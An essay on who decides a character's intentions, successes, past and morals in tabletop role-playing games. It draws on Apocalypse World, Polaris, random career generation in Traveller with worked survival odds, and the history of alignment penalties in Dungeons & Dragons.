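Suppose Nadia played a character like Wren in three different games. In a traditional one, Tom holds all the game master's powers. Apocalypse World, which Baker published in 2010 and later revised with Meguey Baker, keeps a game master, called the Master of Ceremonies, but restricts what that person may do. When the players look to the Master of Ceremonies to find out what happens next, he or she must choose a move from a list, such as announcing future trouble, and the move must follow from what the group has already established. Polaris, a tragedy about the knights of a dying people in the far north, splits the game master's role among several participants. One participant plays a knight, a second, called the Mistaken, plays her enemies and misfortunes, and the other two play the people around her. They swap roles when the game moves to another knight.

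| | Traditional game master | Apocalypse World | Polaris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her intention | Her player, unless magic or something similar takes over | Her player; others can make refusal costly | Her player |
| Her success | The die, against a target the game master sets or takes from the rules | Two six-sided dice, often with a choice for the player; the Master of Ceremonies fills in the rest | Her player and the Mistaken, who bargain in set phrases and sometimes roll |
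| Her past | Her player, if the game master lets it stand | Her player, partly in answer to questions, and the other players where they share it | Her player, along with those who play the people in it |
| Her feelings | Her player, though the game master supplies what she perceives | Her player | Her player |

In all three games, the player decides what the character intends and feels. The games differ more over who decides what happens when she acts and where she came from.

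The way success is decided changes the most. In Polaris, Nadia might say that her knight reaches the gate before it closes. The Mistaken can answer with "But only if" and a condition, perhaps that her brother is left outside. Nadia can accept, add a condition of her own, or use another phrase that resists the demand, and some of these lead to a roll. This is close to the haggling that Lehman mocked in the case of the dragon, except that here everyone has agreed to haggle and knows the permitted moves. The Mistaken doesn't decide that the knight abandons her brother, but play now has to establish whether she would, a question Nadia might never have raised herself.

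In Apocalypse World, a character can try to manipulate another player's character. If the roll goes well, the target's player may earn experience for going along or face a risky roll for refusing. She keeps authority over what her character does, because rules of this kind influence a character's intentions only by changing the consequences.

In traditional play, what a player says about her character's past depends heavily on the game master's permission. In the same EN World thread as the chamberlain, people argued over a player who arrives at a city gate and announces that Francis, the guard on duty, is his character's oldest friend. Some thought that authority over a character must include authority over the character's history. Others replied that even if it did, the player could establish only that Francis had once served there, since he might have died or moved away. They also disagreed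 about whether the game master could then decide that Francis held a grudge. Nadia's remark that Wren learned to climb at the harbour raised no such problem, mainly because it didn't give Wren a useful contact. In Apocalypse World, the Master of Ceremonies is supposed to ask players about their characters' lives and build on the answers, so a player who invents an old friend may be answering one of those questions.

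Games have also separated narration from the rest of the game master's work. A commenter on The Daily Apocalypse, a blog about Apocalypse World and its relatives, credits The Pool (2001) as the first role-playing game he knows of to give players real authority over narration. In earlier games, players could make suggestions, but the game master could reject them. After The Pool, a player who won a roll could sometimes say what the success looked like. In such a game, Nadia could have decided whether the ivy tore, though she would have had no more control over the die.

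Traditional game masters don't all hold the same powers either. *That Thread in Which We Ruminate on the Confluence of Actor Stance* compares three games. In the fourth edition of Dungeons & Dragons, the game master can add things to a scene largely at will. In the Basic rules edited by Tom Moldvay, the game master's prepared map and notes limit these additions. In a Marvel superhero game, the game master must use dice from a pool to make them. Yaruki Zero Games' *Tools for Dreaming* (2018) draws a reason for such limits from improvised theatre. Performers who must begin each sentence with the next letter of the alphabet produce a sillier but more coherent scene than performers who have only been told to improvise.

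### Authority in practice

People's accounts of their own tables suggest that the formal division of authority is a poor guide to who yields in a disagreement. JamesonCourage, a game master posting in the thread on Monte Cook, claimed nearly complete authority. He said that whatever he declares true in the game is true, and a player who disagrees can accept it or leave. But when pemerton pressed him, he said he might tell a player that her character is in a bad mood because of food poisoning, and if she answered that the character was a little annoyed but fine, he would let it go because she knew the character better than he did.

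He was firmer about characters' bodies. When a new player made a low-born character who was five feet eleven, JamesonCourage remarked that this was probably too tall, since poor people in his world averaged about five feet four. He said the height was possible but rare. The player changed it to five feet three. By Baker's principle, everyone assented to the new height, but the player may have been persuaded or just being polite. JamesonCourage had known him for about two months and the rest of the group for more than thirteen years, and the player might have kept the original height if he had been there longer. The account comes from JamesonCourage, who held the power and knew his own reasons but was badly placed to report the player's.

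Players can also make many of the decisions for other players' characters without any official power to do so. Suppose the most experienced player at Nadia's table plans each fight beforehand and tells the others where their characters should stand and whom to attack. Nadia could refuse, but she usually doesn't because he knows the rules better and a mistake might get all their characters killed.

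Giuseppe Femia examined what goes wrong through the "horror stories" that players tell online about what he calls Nightmare Game Masters, including some who forced players into scenarios. He is interested in consent that players gave without knowing what they were agreeing to, a possibility Baker mentioned in his reply to Lehman. Such stories can show what an abuse of authority looks like and why a player might stay through it, but not how common it is, because few people post about uneventful games and the game master's version is usually missing.

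Recordings avoid some of these problems. Jones's 2025 work on dialogic authorship drew on recorded play, and one participant in *RPGing and imagination* recommends a video of Baker running Apocalypse World, in which he sets the players' characters against each other and the rules bring each clash to an agreement. A recording shows who proposed a fact, who changed it, and whether anyone objected, without relying on the memory of the person who won. But people may play differently in front of a camera. A recording also wouldn't settle Lehman's third question, because the microphone picks up no objection if the player of the tall character silently reaches for an eraser.

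## Dice that make a character: random generation in Traveller

The player with the tall character could change the height because he had chosen it, but in Traveller, dice settle much of a character's life before play begins, including whether the character survives to take part. Marc Miller designed the game, and Game Designers' Workshop published it in 1977 as three small black booklets. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry "Traveller" calls it the most commercially successful science-fiction role-playing game to date. Most games of the period started characters as beginners, but a new Traveller character has already had a career, which the player rolls for four years at a time.

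### A career in four-year terms

The player first rolls two six-sided dice for each of six characteristics: Strength, Dexterity, Endurance, Intelligence, Education and Social Standing. The scores range from 2 to 12, average 7, and stay in the order rolled. RockyMountainNavy's *#TravellerRPG Tuesday* quotes Miller's concession that some characters will look unsatisfactory and his instruction to use them anyway, since a career may improve them. He suggests that a character who seems beyond help join the accident-prone Scout Corps "with a subconscious view to suicide". According to a reader's comment on Grognardia's *Deathwish* (2024), the 1981 edition used milder wording that only mentioned the Scouts' low survival rate.

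At eighteen, the character tries to enlist in the Navy, Marines, Army, Scouts, Merchants or a catch-all service named Other. The player picks the service and rolls two dice, with bonuses for suitable characteristics. Joining the Marines requires a 9 or higher, while joining the Army requires only a 5 or higher. If the roll fails, the character is drafted, and a roll of one die determines the service.

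The player rolls for survival in each four-year term, and the character dies if the roll fails. In services that have ranks, a survivor can roll for a commission as an officer and then for promotion, and success at either earns an extra skill. For each skill, the player chooses a table, such as service skills or advanced education, and rolls a die to determine the entry. The player then decides whether to try for another term. A low roll forces the character out, and a 12 forces him to stay.

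RockyMountainNavy (2024), in *TTRPG Roll 24-17*, took a scout named Jhon Mowrow through the whole process in eleven minutes, using the 1977 rules.

| Stage | The player chooses | The dice decide | Jhon Mowrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characteristics | Nothing | All six scores | Strength 8, Dexterity 9, Endurance 9, Intelligence 7, Education 9, Social Standing 3 |
| Enlistment | Which service to try | Whether he gets in, and where the draft sends him if not | Joins the Scouts |
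| Survival | Nothing | Whether he lives | Survives four terms |
| Rank | Nothing much | Commission and promotion | Scouts have no ranks |
| Skills | Which table to roll on | Which skill he learns | Navigation, Mechanical, Electronic, Jack of all Trades, and a second level of Pilot |
| Re-enlistment | Whether to try to stay | Whether he can stay, or has to | Leaves after the fourth term |
| Ageing, from 34 | Nothing | Which physical scores fall | Loses a point each of Strength and Endurance |
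| Leaving | Cash or benefits, for each roll | How much, or what | 80,000 credits, a low-class passage and a scout ship |

At half of these stages, the player chooses which roll to make and whether to make another, but never the result. These choices still matter. Idraluna Archives' *One Hundred-thousand Travellers* describes a program for generating characters in bulk, by a blogger who had already done the same for Traveller's planets. Dice were enough for the planets, but for the characters the blogger also had to invent a way to make the player's choices of service, skill tables and when to leave.

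### Jhon Mowrow's chances

Scouts need 7+ on two dice to survive a term, and a character with an Endurance of 9 or more adds 2 to the roll. *Traveller And Dying Before You Play* (2014) gives these figures, and Idraluna's program uses the same ones. Of the 36 ways two dice can fall, 21 total 7 or more and 30 total 5 or more, so the chances are:

- without the bonus, 21/36 or 58% a term, and (21/36)⁴ or about 12% over four terms
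- with the bonus, 30/36 or 83% a term, and (30/36)⁴ or about 48% over four terms

Mowrow rolled a 9 for Endurance. If he had rolled an 8, his chance of reaching 34 in the Scouts would have been a quarter as high.

The player's choice of service affected Mowrow's survival even more than that one point of Endurance did. Merchants survive on 5+ and get the same bonus for an Intelligence of 7, which Mowrow had. As a Merchant, he would have failed only on a double one and had an 89% chance of surviving four terms. By sending him to the Scouts, the player gave up nearly half of that chance for other attractions, chiefly the possibility of getting a ship.

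Each roll on the Scouts' benefits table has a one in six chance of producing the ship. Mowrow used two of his four leaving rolls on this table and two for cash, giving him a 31% chance of getting the ship. Using all four on the benefits table would have raised it to 52%. Under the rules, he may use the ship as he likes, but he can't sell or mortgage it.

He also left at a good time, because ageing had reduced his Endurance to 8 and he would not have had the survival bonus in a fifth term.

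### Why a character could die

In Stargazer's *Interview with Marc Miller*, Miller traced death during character creation to the game's early testing. Traveller characters don't rise through levels, so most of what they will ever know comes from their careers. Many testers kept their characters in service until they had rich retirees with long lists of skills. Miller felt this needed some risk, so he added the chance of dying.

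The most dangerous career, the scouts, also offers the greatest rewards. *Traveller And Dying Before You Play* points out that a scout can leave after a single term with a ship and owe no payments on it. The only other way to start with a ship is to become a merchant captain, which takes at least four terms with a promotion in each. Scouts also have the best access to Jack of all Trades, a skill players prize because it helps with almost anything.

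Idraluna Archives' *One Hundred-thousand Travellers pt. 2* tested how a player's decision to stop affects a character's survival. Among 292 simulated scouts who tried to leave the service once they had three skill rolls, 45% survived. When the same scouts never left voluntarily, only 7% survived, and they averaged only about one more skill roll each because so many died early. For merchants, the survival rates were 92% and 41%. The survival rolls are equally hard under both policies, so the difference comes entirely from the player's decision to stop.

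But when a character dies, the player loses only time. A commenter on Grognardia's *Traveller Distinctives* (2025) remembered parties full of decorated veterans, because anyone whose character died could start again and so had every reason to push for the maximum. His account fits the odds. About 28% of new characters have an Endurance of 9 or more, so if every character joins the Scouts and stays as long as possible, roughly 22% will survive four terms. A player who keeps trying will get such a scout in four or five attempts on average. A player who discards every character except the kind he wanted has largely chosen that character, even if he rolled each number honestly. Some groups gave the dead characters to the referee to use as living non-player characters.

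Later editions made the roll less deadly. The 1981 revision offered an optional rule that replaced death with an injury, after which the character left the service two years into the term. MegaTraveller (1986) kept a similar option. In Mongoose Publishing's 2008 version, a failed roll leads to a table of mishaps. In Mongoose's *Traveller SRD*, a scout might have to hitch-hike home after his ship is damaged, or might start a conflict between the Imperium and a minor world. He has to leave the service and loses that term's benefit roll, but he usually lives. An injury can still kill him if it reduces a characteristic to zero and he can't pay for treatment.

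A poster in *Classic Traveller*, a thread on the EN World forum, objected that the milder rule gives players no reason to stop. A player who had finally rolled a pilot would once have stopped after a term or two for fear of losing him. If failure only ends the career, the player may as well continue until it happens, and characters end up with too many skills for a game in which two dice decide most things. The objection seems right about the 1981 option, which does the character little harm. Mongoose's mishaps can leave him with enemies or a missing limb, so players still have a reason to stop.

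### From three dice to twenty-seven points

Dungeons & Dragons began with less choice than Traveller and has since moved much further from chance. In the 1974 rules, the referee rolled three six-sided dice for each of a character's six abilities, and the player then picked a class to suit the scores. Gary Gygax complained in the *Dungeon Masters Guide* (1979) that players had to make too many attempts this way before getting a suitable character. The first of the book's four alternatives was to roll four dice for each score, drop the lowest and arrange the six totals freely. The second edition (1989) went back to listing three dice in order as its first method, but the third (2000) made four dice the standard and also offered a fixed set of scores and a budget of points.

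The 2024 rules give players three options:

- Standard array: the player assigns the scores 15, 14, 13, 12, 10 and 8.
- Random generation: the player rolls four dice and drops the lowest, six times, then assigns the totals.
- Point cost: the player has 27 points to buy scores from 8 to 15, and high scores cost more. A 15 costs 9 points.

A character's background then adds three points in total, spread over two or three abilities. Wren's Strength of 16 could therefore be a 15 plus one point from a background such as Sailor, which would suit her childhood at the harbour. The table shows how likely Nadia is to be able to give her a 15 or higher, before the background bonus, under each method.

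| Method | Chance of 15 or more in Strength |
|---|---|
| Three dice, in order | 9% |
| Four dice, drop the lowest, in order | 23% |
| Four dice, drop the lowest, arranged freely | 79% |
| Standard array | Certain |
| Point cost | Certain, for a third of the budget |

The fourth die improves Wren's scores without giving Nadia anything to decide. The larger jump, from 23% to 79%, comes from letting her rearrange the scores, so she can put her best roll in Strength. With the array, the result no longer depends on luck.

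Replacing dice with the array or points gives some control to the player and some to the game's designers. Nadia can arrange the array's numbers in 720 ways, but the designers chose the numbers. Before any increases, about one in eleven characters rolled with four dice has an 18, while a character made with the array or points can't have an 18 or a 5. Nadia can make Wren strong every time, but she can't make her exceptionally strong or extremely clumsy, even if she wants to.

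### For and against the dice

The usual case for rolling is that it produces people the player would not have invented. Grognardia describes Traveller's survivors as often quirky, sometimes underpowered and quite unlike the characters its writer would have chosen to make. It also argues that a character earns a past by taking risks for it. Enceledean's *Running Traveller* likes rolling partly because it dislikes writing backstories and finds spending points dull, while Traveller supplies a history and an enjoyable session along the way. RockyMountainNavy credits the game with a lasting habit of playing whatever character the dice produce, and struggles with games that ask for a character concept first.

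How well random creation works also depends on what the game demands of its characters. Payn usually dislikes it but, in *Payn's Ponderings Traveller Chargen*, makes an exception for Traveller, which doesn't require a group to fill a set of combat roles. A steward with no weapon skills can be useful aboard a ship. In a game that expects every character to fight, the same rolls could leave a player with little to do for months.

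The main objection to rolling is that it is unfair. If two players roll four dice for each of six scores and drop the lowest die each time, their characters' totals will differ by ten points or more about one time in three. Both players had the same chances, but they have to keep the results for the whole campaign. Traveller widens the gap because early luck improves later rolls, as Mowrow's Endurance did.

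Players may also not want the character they get. Someone who hoped to play a marine may end up with a merchant after failing the enlistment roll and rolling one die for the draft. In a comment on *Traveller And Dying Before You Play*, a player of Advanced Dungeons & Dragons recalled that paladins, a class of holy knights, needed a Charisma of 17, and that he always got one "one way or the other" when he wanted to play a paladin. The chance of rolling at least 17 on three fair dice is under 2%, but for him the requirement affected only what he wrote on the sheet.

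Groups can also combine chance with choice. In *Character Generation*, atpollard lets Traveller players rearrange their rolls or instead divide 48 points among the six characteristics. Rolling two dice for each characteristic gives an average total of 42, and Idraluna puts the best fifth of rolled characters above 47. Players who divide the points therefore get both control and a higher total than most rolled characters, so those who still roll presumably do it for the surprise.

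### Turning numbers into a person

A finished Traveller character is a row of scores and a short list of skills. RockyMountainNavy's *TTRPG Roll 26-9* (2026) calls working out what the rolls mean a game in itself. The rolls leave a lot open to interpretation, as two merchants made by different bloggers show.

The first is Bruce Filbert, from *Character #20* (2026). The blogger who created him even let a die choose which service he would try. Bruce became an officer, missed every later promotion and reached level 2 in Vacc Suit, the skill of working in a spacesuit. When he only just passed a survival roll, the blogger decided that Bruce's ship had gone astray during a jump between stars. Bruce signed on again because he liked being a steward.

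The merchant in *Character-A-Day Day 2* also missed promotions and reached level 2 in Vacc Suit. His player concluded that his employers didn't appreciate him, and took the spacesuit skill as proof that they had left him in an airless void for most of four years. Merchant officers need a roll of 10+ for promotion, so without a bonus five out of six miss it in any term. Both men's rolls were ordinary, and only their players' explanations made one contented and the other bitter.

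A player's explanation for a character's history can differ from the reason in the rules. Necropraxis' *Traveller* follows an army officer with an Intelligence of 4 and a Social Standing of 12, which makes him a baron. He barely survived his first term, then earned a promotion in each of the next three. His player decided that the officer's family had used its influence to get him into the army and speed up his promotions, and that he took risks to prove he deserved it. But the army's rolls give no bonus for Social Standing. His Dexterity and Endurance helped him enlist, and his bonus for promotion came from his Education. Nobody in the fiction could know that, so the family's influence is still a good explanation, and another player can learn far more from it about how he will behave than from his Education score.

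The rolls set limits on the character. The baron can't be a brilliant strategist, and Mowrow didn't spend his twenties in the navy. Later editions narrow the player's part by putting more of the explanation into the tables. In the 1977 edition, the player had to supply the reason for a missed promotion. In Mongoose's edition, a roll on the event table can mean that enemy ships ambushed a scout. He must then roll to escape or bargain, and he gains an enemy either way. The designers wrote that episode and a roll selected it, which leaves the player to decide how the scout feels about it. Once play starts, the player also decides how the scout behaves, although in Pendragon dice can settle a character's behavior too.

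Some explanations of dice results also need other people's agreement. Bruce's Endurance was 3, which his creator first explained as the result of chain smoking. He then wondered whether anyone smokes in space in Traveller, and settled on asthma instead. Bruce's creator was working alone and could decide this himself, but at a table he would have had to ask the referee.

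## Rules that state a character's morals: alignment in Dungeons & Dragons

Dungeons & Dragons characters have had an alignment since 1974. Alignment is a label for a character's moral outlook, such as "lawful good" or "chaotic evil". Traveller's character sheet has no entry for honesty, although its dice can make a character weak, clumsy or titled. In Dungeons & Dragons, the player chooses an alignment when creating the character, but for about thirty years the rules also let the game master overrule that choice, often with a penalty, if the character's conduct didn't match.

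Most groups let players decide what their characters think and value. With alignment, the player picks a word that the designers defined, and the game master judges whether it still fits the character.

### From sides in a war to nine labels

Alignment began as a way to sort armies in Chainmail, the miniature wargame that preceded Dungeons & Dragons. Chainmail listed its fantastic creatures under Law, Neutral and Chaos so that players could tell which might plausibly fight together. Tales from the Border Baronies quotes a passage from the game that calls it impossible to draw a distinct line between good and evil creatures. The 1974 Dungeons & Dragons rules kept the three headings and told each player to choose a "stance" before the game began. JDM (2009), in *The Changing Meaning of "Alignment" in OD&D*, reads this as an allegiance more than a moral code, though he notes that the list for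 Chaos included "Evil High Priests". The original booklets had no spell for detecting a character's alignment.

In February 1976, Gygax separated order from goodness in *The Meaning of Law and Chaos in Dungeons & Dragons*. He admitted that "lawful" and "good" had meant nearly the same thing to him when he wrote the game, but now argued that strict laws could be cruel and that a disorderly people could be kind. Combining the two distinctions gave four alignments, and neutrality made a fifth. His examples were the paladin, a holy knight, for lawful good; elves for chaotic good; the vampire for lawful evil; the demon for chaotic evil; and elementals for neutral.

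Advanced Dungeons & Dragons, published between 1977 and 1979, added alignments such as "neutral good" and "lawful neutral" to make a three-by-three grid. Gygax later said he had never used a five-alignment system, but he had set one out in his own article.

| Version | Labels | What could follow from misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Law, Neutrality, Chaos | No general procedure |
| 1976 article | Five | A new label, and sometimes a new class |
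| 1977 Basic rules | The same five | A new label and a loss of experience points |
| Advanced, 1977–79 | Nine | A new label and the loss of a level; paladins could also lose their status |
| Second edition, 1989 | Nine | A new label and a penalty in experience; paladins could also lose their status |
| Third edition, 2000 | Nine | Loss of powers for paladins and some others |
| Fourth edition, 2008 | Lawful good, good, unaligned, evil, chaotic evil | Almost nothing |
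| 2014 and 2024 | Nine, plus "unaligned" for creatures that act on instinct | Almost nothing |

The line of development wasn't quite this straight, because the 1981 Basic Set went back to law, neutrality and chaos alone.

### How a game master changed a label

Gygax's 1976 article described a chart for tracking each character's alignment. A new character starts at the centre of the area for her alignment, and the game master moves her after each week of play based on her actions. Stronger conduct moves her farther. For example, being principled is more lawful than being reliable, and being righteous is more lawful still. Gygax conceded that these adjustments would often be subjective. A character could make up for one deed with an opposite one, and JDM remembers players who took this literally and did equal and opposite things to stay neutral. A character who perfectly followed any alignment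 except neutrality would eventually move off the chart and into another plane of existence.

The 1979 *Dungeon Masters Guide*, whose text appears in 1eonline.info's *Alignment*, made this a regular duty. Suppose Ines, another player at Tom's table, runs a chaotic good fighter called Garrick, who has reached fifth level.

1. Tom keeps track of what Garrick does. Over several sessions, Garrick takes food and money from villagers who have helped him.
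2. Tom judges that these are no longer isolated lapses and that Garrick has drifted away from good.
3. He tells Ines that Garrick is now chaotic neutral. One major act could have changed the label at once.
4. Garrick falls to the very beginning of fourth level and loses the hit points and abilities that he gained at fifth.

The penalty comes from a separate passage, reproduced in *Changing Alignment* on 1eonline.info. If Garrick's own conduct caused the change, the loss is permanent, and he has to earn the level again. Each alignment also has a secret language. Until he regains his old level, Garrick can't converse in the language of his old alignment and can barely signal in that of his new one. The *Guide* advises game masters not to tell players about the penalty beforehand, so that anyone who changes alignment for convenience learns a lesson. Ines may therefore have agreed to write "chaotic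 good" on the sheet without knowing about the penalty.

Without magic, a character is supposed to move only one square on the grid at a time. Going from lawful good to chaotic evil would take four changes, and the character would lose four levels. But in the *Guide*'s own example of a major act, a lawful evil character who defies the law to help the cause of chaotic good may become chaotic neutral, which is three squares away. A game master could therefore use the book to support either a lenient or a harsh ruling.

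Paladins had more to lose, because their class gave them magical powers in return for good conduct. In the 1976 article, a paladin who strays outside a marked area of the chart must immediately seek a divine quest or receive divine intervention, or stop being a paladin forever. In the 1979 text, game masters are to keep "rigid control" over such characters, since the restrictions balance the benefits. Doing nothing could also count as misconduct. In an example from 1eonline.info, the party plans to poison a monster within a paladin's hearing. The game master shouldn't let someone lead the paladin away for a few rounds, and should warn the player that failing to act will count as a voluntary change of alignment.

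The 1978 *Players Handbook* also permanently took away a paladin's status if she knowingly and willingly committed a single evil act, and later editions kept a version of the rule. In the third edition's wording, which a poster quotes in *This is the question?* (2007), a paladin loses her spells and special abilities if she stops being lawful good, willfully commits an evil act or grossly violates her code. She keeps her skill with weapons and armour. A single chaotic act does not have this effect unless it also breaks the code or changes her alignment.

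Gygax was less methodical at his own table. In an answer preserved in 1eonline.info's *Appendix III*, he said he tracked alignment in his head. If a player blatantly ignored a character's alignment, Gygax said so in front of the group, reasoning that the other characters would have noticed too.

### Description and instruction

An alignment can be a description of how a character behaves or an instruction for how the character must behave. Suppose Garrick, who is "chaotic good", robs his hosts. If his alignment is a description, it has become inaccurate and Tom corrects it, but if it is an instruction, Ines is playing him wrongly.

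The early rules used both readings. In the 1979 text, alignment delineates how creatures behave, which gives the game master a guide to playing monsters, but for player characters "behavior determines actual alignment". On its own, the rule for player characters would let a player act freely and learn her character's alignment afterwards. But the same book also tells the game master to demand strict adherence from paladins and to take a level from any character whose alignment changes. There would be no reason for that penalty if alignment only described how a character had behaved.

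A commenter under JDM's article defended penalties on the grounds that alignments bring advantages, such as the use of a magic sword that only chaotic good characters can wield. Without penalties, players would adopt whichever alignment was useful at the moment. On this view, players accept the risk of a penalty in return for the advantages. That seems to fit the paladin, who receives powers for being good. It fits Garrick less well, since he loses a level even though he may never have gained anything from his alignment.

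The two readings also divide authorship differently. If alignment is a description, Ines creates Garrick's morals through his deeds, though Tom decides how to interpret those deeds. If it is an instruction, the alignment she chose before the first session limits what she can choose now. The designers defined that alignment, and Tom decides what it requires.

The helm of opposite alignment, a magic helmet, is the clearest example of alignment as an instruction. A lawful good knight who puts it on becomes chaotic evil. He has done nothing evil yet, so the new label can't summarize his conduct. According to the *Guide*, he should want to keep his new alignment, and the game master is responsible for seeing that the player acts accordingly. The player still speaks for the knight but no longer decides what he values.

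The knight loses a level, as with any alignment change, but an involuntary change can be reversed. Someone must first restore the old alignment, by magic or divine intervention. The knight then atones through a cleric of that alignment and gives up treasure worth at least 10,000 gold pieces for each of his levels, or completes a quest instead.

In the second edition's example of such a helmet, a ranger named Beornhelm escapes the penalty because he wants his old alignment back. But a ranger whom the helmet had really changed would be content with the new one. The player wants the old Beornhelm back, and the example attributes that wish to the character. Fine's division helps to sort out this kind of confusion between levels.

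### The rector who surrendered

A game master described a harder case in *Yet another paladin allignment call (long)*. He had created a telepathic rector as a villain the party would feel no remorse about killing. When the rector lost the fight and surrendered to stand trial, the paladin executed him. The game master thought the paladin might lose his powers for this, so he asked the player why the character hadn't accepted the surrender.

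The player answered that the nearest outpost was a week away and had no magic for trying a man who could control both judge and jury. The player also argued that nobody could tell what the man might do on the journey, and that he was too dangerous to let live. The game master ruled that the act wasn't evil, "though it came close", partly because the battle was still going on.

The player has a claim to the final decision because he usually decides what his paladin intends, and killing a helpless man out of anger is a different act from killing one whom nobody can disarm. But he gave his reasons only when the game master asked for them, and a player whose paladin could lose magical powers has a motive to come up with good ones.

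The game master's claim rests on his right to decide what counts as evil in his world and his sole authority to remove the paladin's powers. But he had also largely created the situation he was judging. He had chosen the telepathy and made the rector hateful, and he could have placed a prison nearby. If he had removed the powers, the player could fairly have complained of being punished for the game master's scenario.

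Someone could also appeal to the text. The paladin rule mentions a willful evil act without saying how to recognise one, so a player who wanted an answer had to look elsewhere, and the published answers disagree:

- In the 1977 Basic rules, killing or torturing a prisoner is the example of how a "good" character might act against her alignment.
- An early ruling in Dragon magazine's Sage Advice column, which 1eonline.info reproduces, makes it evil to kill an opponent when the killer knows another way to overcome him.
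- A later ruling makes a finishing blow neither good nor evil in itself. Another poster typed it out for italianranma, in *Dragon Magazine #341 p82*. It may be the best way to deal with an unconscious troll that will otherwise heal, but stabbing an innocent merchant in his shop is another matter.
- Gygax wrote in 2004 that a paladin might well execute captives who had just converted to lawful good, because this would save their souls before they could slip back. *Gary Gygax quotes* includes the remark.

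The Basic rules count against the paladin. Under the early Sage Advice ruling, the answer depends on whether he knew of another way, and so again on the player's explanation. Under the later one, it depends on what sort of man the rector was, which the game master had decided. Gygax's remark would allow the killing of prisoners far less dangerous than the rector, and many players would find it appalling.

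Individual game masters disagree just as much, and a player could lose a paladin's powers for killing a prisoner at one table and for releasing him at another. In *Paladin behavior question*, one game master lists killing a surrendered foe among the things a paladin can't do. Another wrote on the same forum that no paladin he had seen would release evil creatures among the common folk, and that one who did would become a plain fighter.

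A third player had tried imprisoning his captives, but corrupt guards released them or friends broke them out. His paladin began offering prisoners a choice of a cell with no trial until the land was safe, religious instruction in a cell, or judgement on the spot. When a pirate captain chose judgement and spat at him, the paladin gave him an hour to pray and then beheaded him. The other players were shocked, but two posters approved when the story came up in *TSR Q&A with Gary Gygax* (Gygax, 2002), a long-running forum thread. One of them approved because the execution was so lawful in such a lawless place.

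In most of these games the game master's verdict stood because the rules let him impose the penalty. The group still had to accept it, as Baker's principle implies. Gygax told a questioner in the same thread that a game master may change any rule, but that a wise one will do so with the players' advice and consent.

### What the words mean, and to whom

The rector's case was difficult partly because the definitions in the 1979 *Guide* conflict. It first defines good by each creature's right to life, relative freedom and the prospect of happiness. A few paragraphs later, it says lawful good characters believe that good is best defined as whatever most benefits the greater number of decent, thinking creatures. A poster in *Paladin Design Goals ... WotC Blog* objects that this combines equal rights with utilitarianism, the view that one should produce the greatest overall benefit, and that neither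 suits a medieval ideal of knighthood. The paladin can therefore cite the *Guide* to justify sparing the rector because he has a right to life, or killing him to protect everyone he might control.

Gygax knew that groups would differ. In 1976 he wrote that good and evil depend on "some ethos" and that his own ethos partly determined where he placed creatures on the chart. The *Guide* makes the game master responsible for setting the boundaries. Differences between groups do little harm, since each can have its own idea of a paladin, but players may not share their own game master's idea. 1eonline.info's *Making Law Out of Chaos*, a Dragon magazine article, describes conflict as inevitable when a player believes he is being true to his character's alignment and others disagree.

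A player could choose a character's alignment and then have very little left to decide, because the game master interpreted what it meant. In *Playing Paragon* (The Space Gamer, 1981), a player recalls rolling up a first paladin, the affable Astolph, and asking whether he could weep, marry, joke, make awful puns or sympathise with an evil foe. The fourteen-year-old game master answered no to everything because Astolph was "absolute lawful good". The player suspected that the game master had got his idea of a paladin from the musical *Camelot*.

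The rules also assigned alignments to whole peoples. In 1974, according to a commenter on JDM's article, only humans and lycanthropes (people who turn into animals) were listed under all three alignments. Later books gave most intelligent creatures a single alignment, which was evil for many of them, including orcs and drow (dark elves). Critics object that this treats a people as wicked by birth, which resembles real racism. It also encourages a game master to decide what an orc will do before considering what that particular orc wants.

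Players have sometimes refused to behave as such labels suggest. *'How Do You Want to Do This?'* (French, 2024) describes *Escape from the Bloodkeep*, a 2019 recorded-play series in which six professional performers played a dark lord's generals after his death. The Dungeon Master, Brennan Lee Mulligan, had prepared a battle map because he expected the generals to fight each other to the death. They united behind one heir instead, and Mulligan hastily reused the map for a siege by an outside enemy.

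French's view that this challenges fantasy's usual idea of evil is persuasive as an account of the story, but the alignment label had never required treachery. Gygax recalled that three lawful evil characters in his own campaign adventured together fairly often and never attacked one another, mainly because there were easier targets.

### The case for keeping alignment

Alignment suits the cosmology of many Dungeons & Dragons settings, where good and evil are forces as well as opinions, with gods and whole planes of existence devoted to them. A commenter on JDM's article argues that such a world needs absolute definitions. A priest can cast a spell to find out whether a stranger is evil, and everyone at the table has to treat the result as a fact. Another commenter replies that a paladin who knows where devils live still doesn't know whether to kill a baby orc. The game master still has to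 decide which acts count as evil in that world.

A two-word alignment can also give a starting point to a beginner who has never had to decide how a knight or a thief would behave, though it won't supply the character's personality. Gygax came to describe alignment similarly, as a general template for the player. He suggested that players keep their alignments private, since the characters might not think in such categories, and said he shuddered when players began announcing them to each other.

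Penalties gave moral choices stakes. If a paladin can lose her powers for wrongdoing, a player who refuses an easy but wicked solution protects them, and one who accepts it visibly sacrifices them. The third edition extended the stakes to other characters through spells that affected people according to their alignment. Gamegrene's *When The Moral Compass Goes Haywire* called the edition's assurance that alignment was no straitjacket "cold comfort" when the wrong alignment could get a character killed without a saving throw.

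### Why the penalties went

The rules began to treat alignment as a description of a character's behavior before they stopped enforcing it. The second edition's game master's guide, as the Advanced Dungeons & Dragons 2nd Edition Wiki reproduces it, treats changes of alignment as part of how people grow, and suggests there is more cause for concern if nobody in a campaign ever changes. It gives no measure of when a change has occurred and leaves the game master to judge this from the players' actions. Gamegrene reports that the third edition recommends answering "prove it" to a player who announces that her neutral good character is now chaotic good. In that edition, a character's actions determined her alignment, except that paladins still had to obey theirs.

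By 2014 the designers had removed nearly every rule that depended on alignment. Classes no longer required particular alignments, and most spells worked the same on characters of any alignment. A paladin no longer had to be lawful good. She now swore one of several oaths, and the game master could still impose consequences if she broke it.

Gygax attributed the problems with alignment to game masters misusing it. In 2005 he wrote that he had meant it mainly for developing a world's nations and peoples, and as a measure of players' performance, and that he was sorry he hadn't stressed this from the start. He may have understated the fault in his own text, since game masters who charted their players' conduct and took away levels were following the 1979 instructions.

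The disputes were probably a strong reason to drop the penalty, which meant that one player stood to lose from every disagreement about ethics. The game master who wouldn't free prisoners had given up alignments long before because of such arguments. Without the penalty, the group could disagree about whether the rector's death was evil and keep playing.

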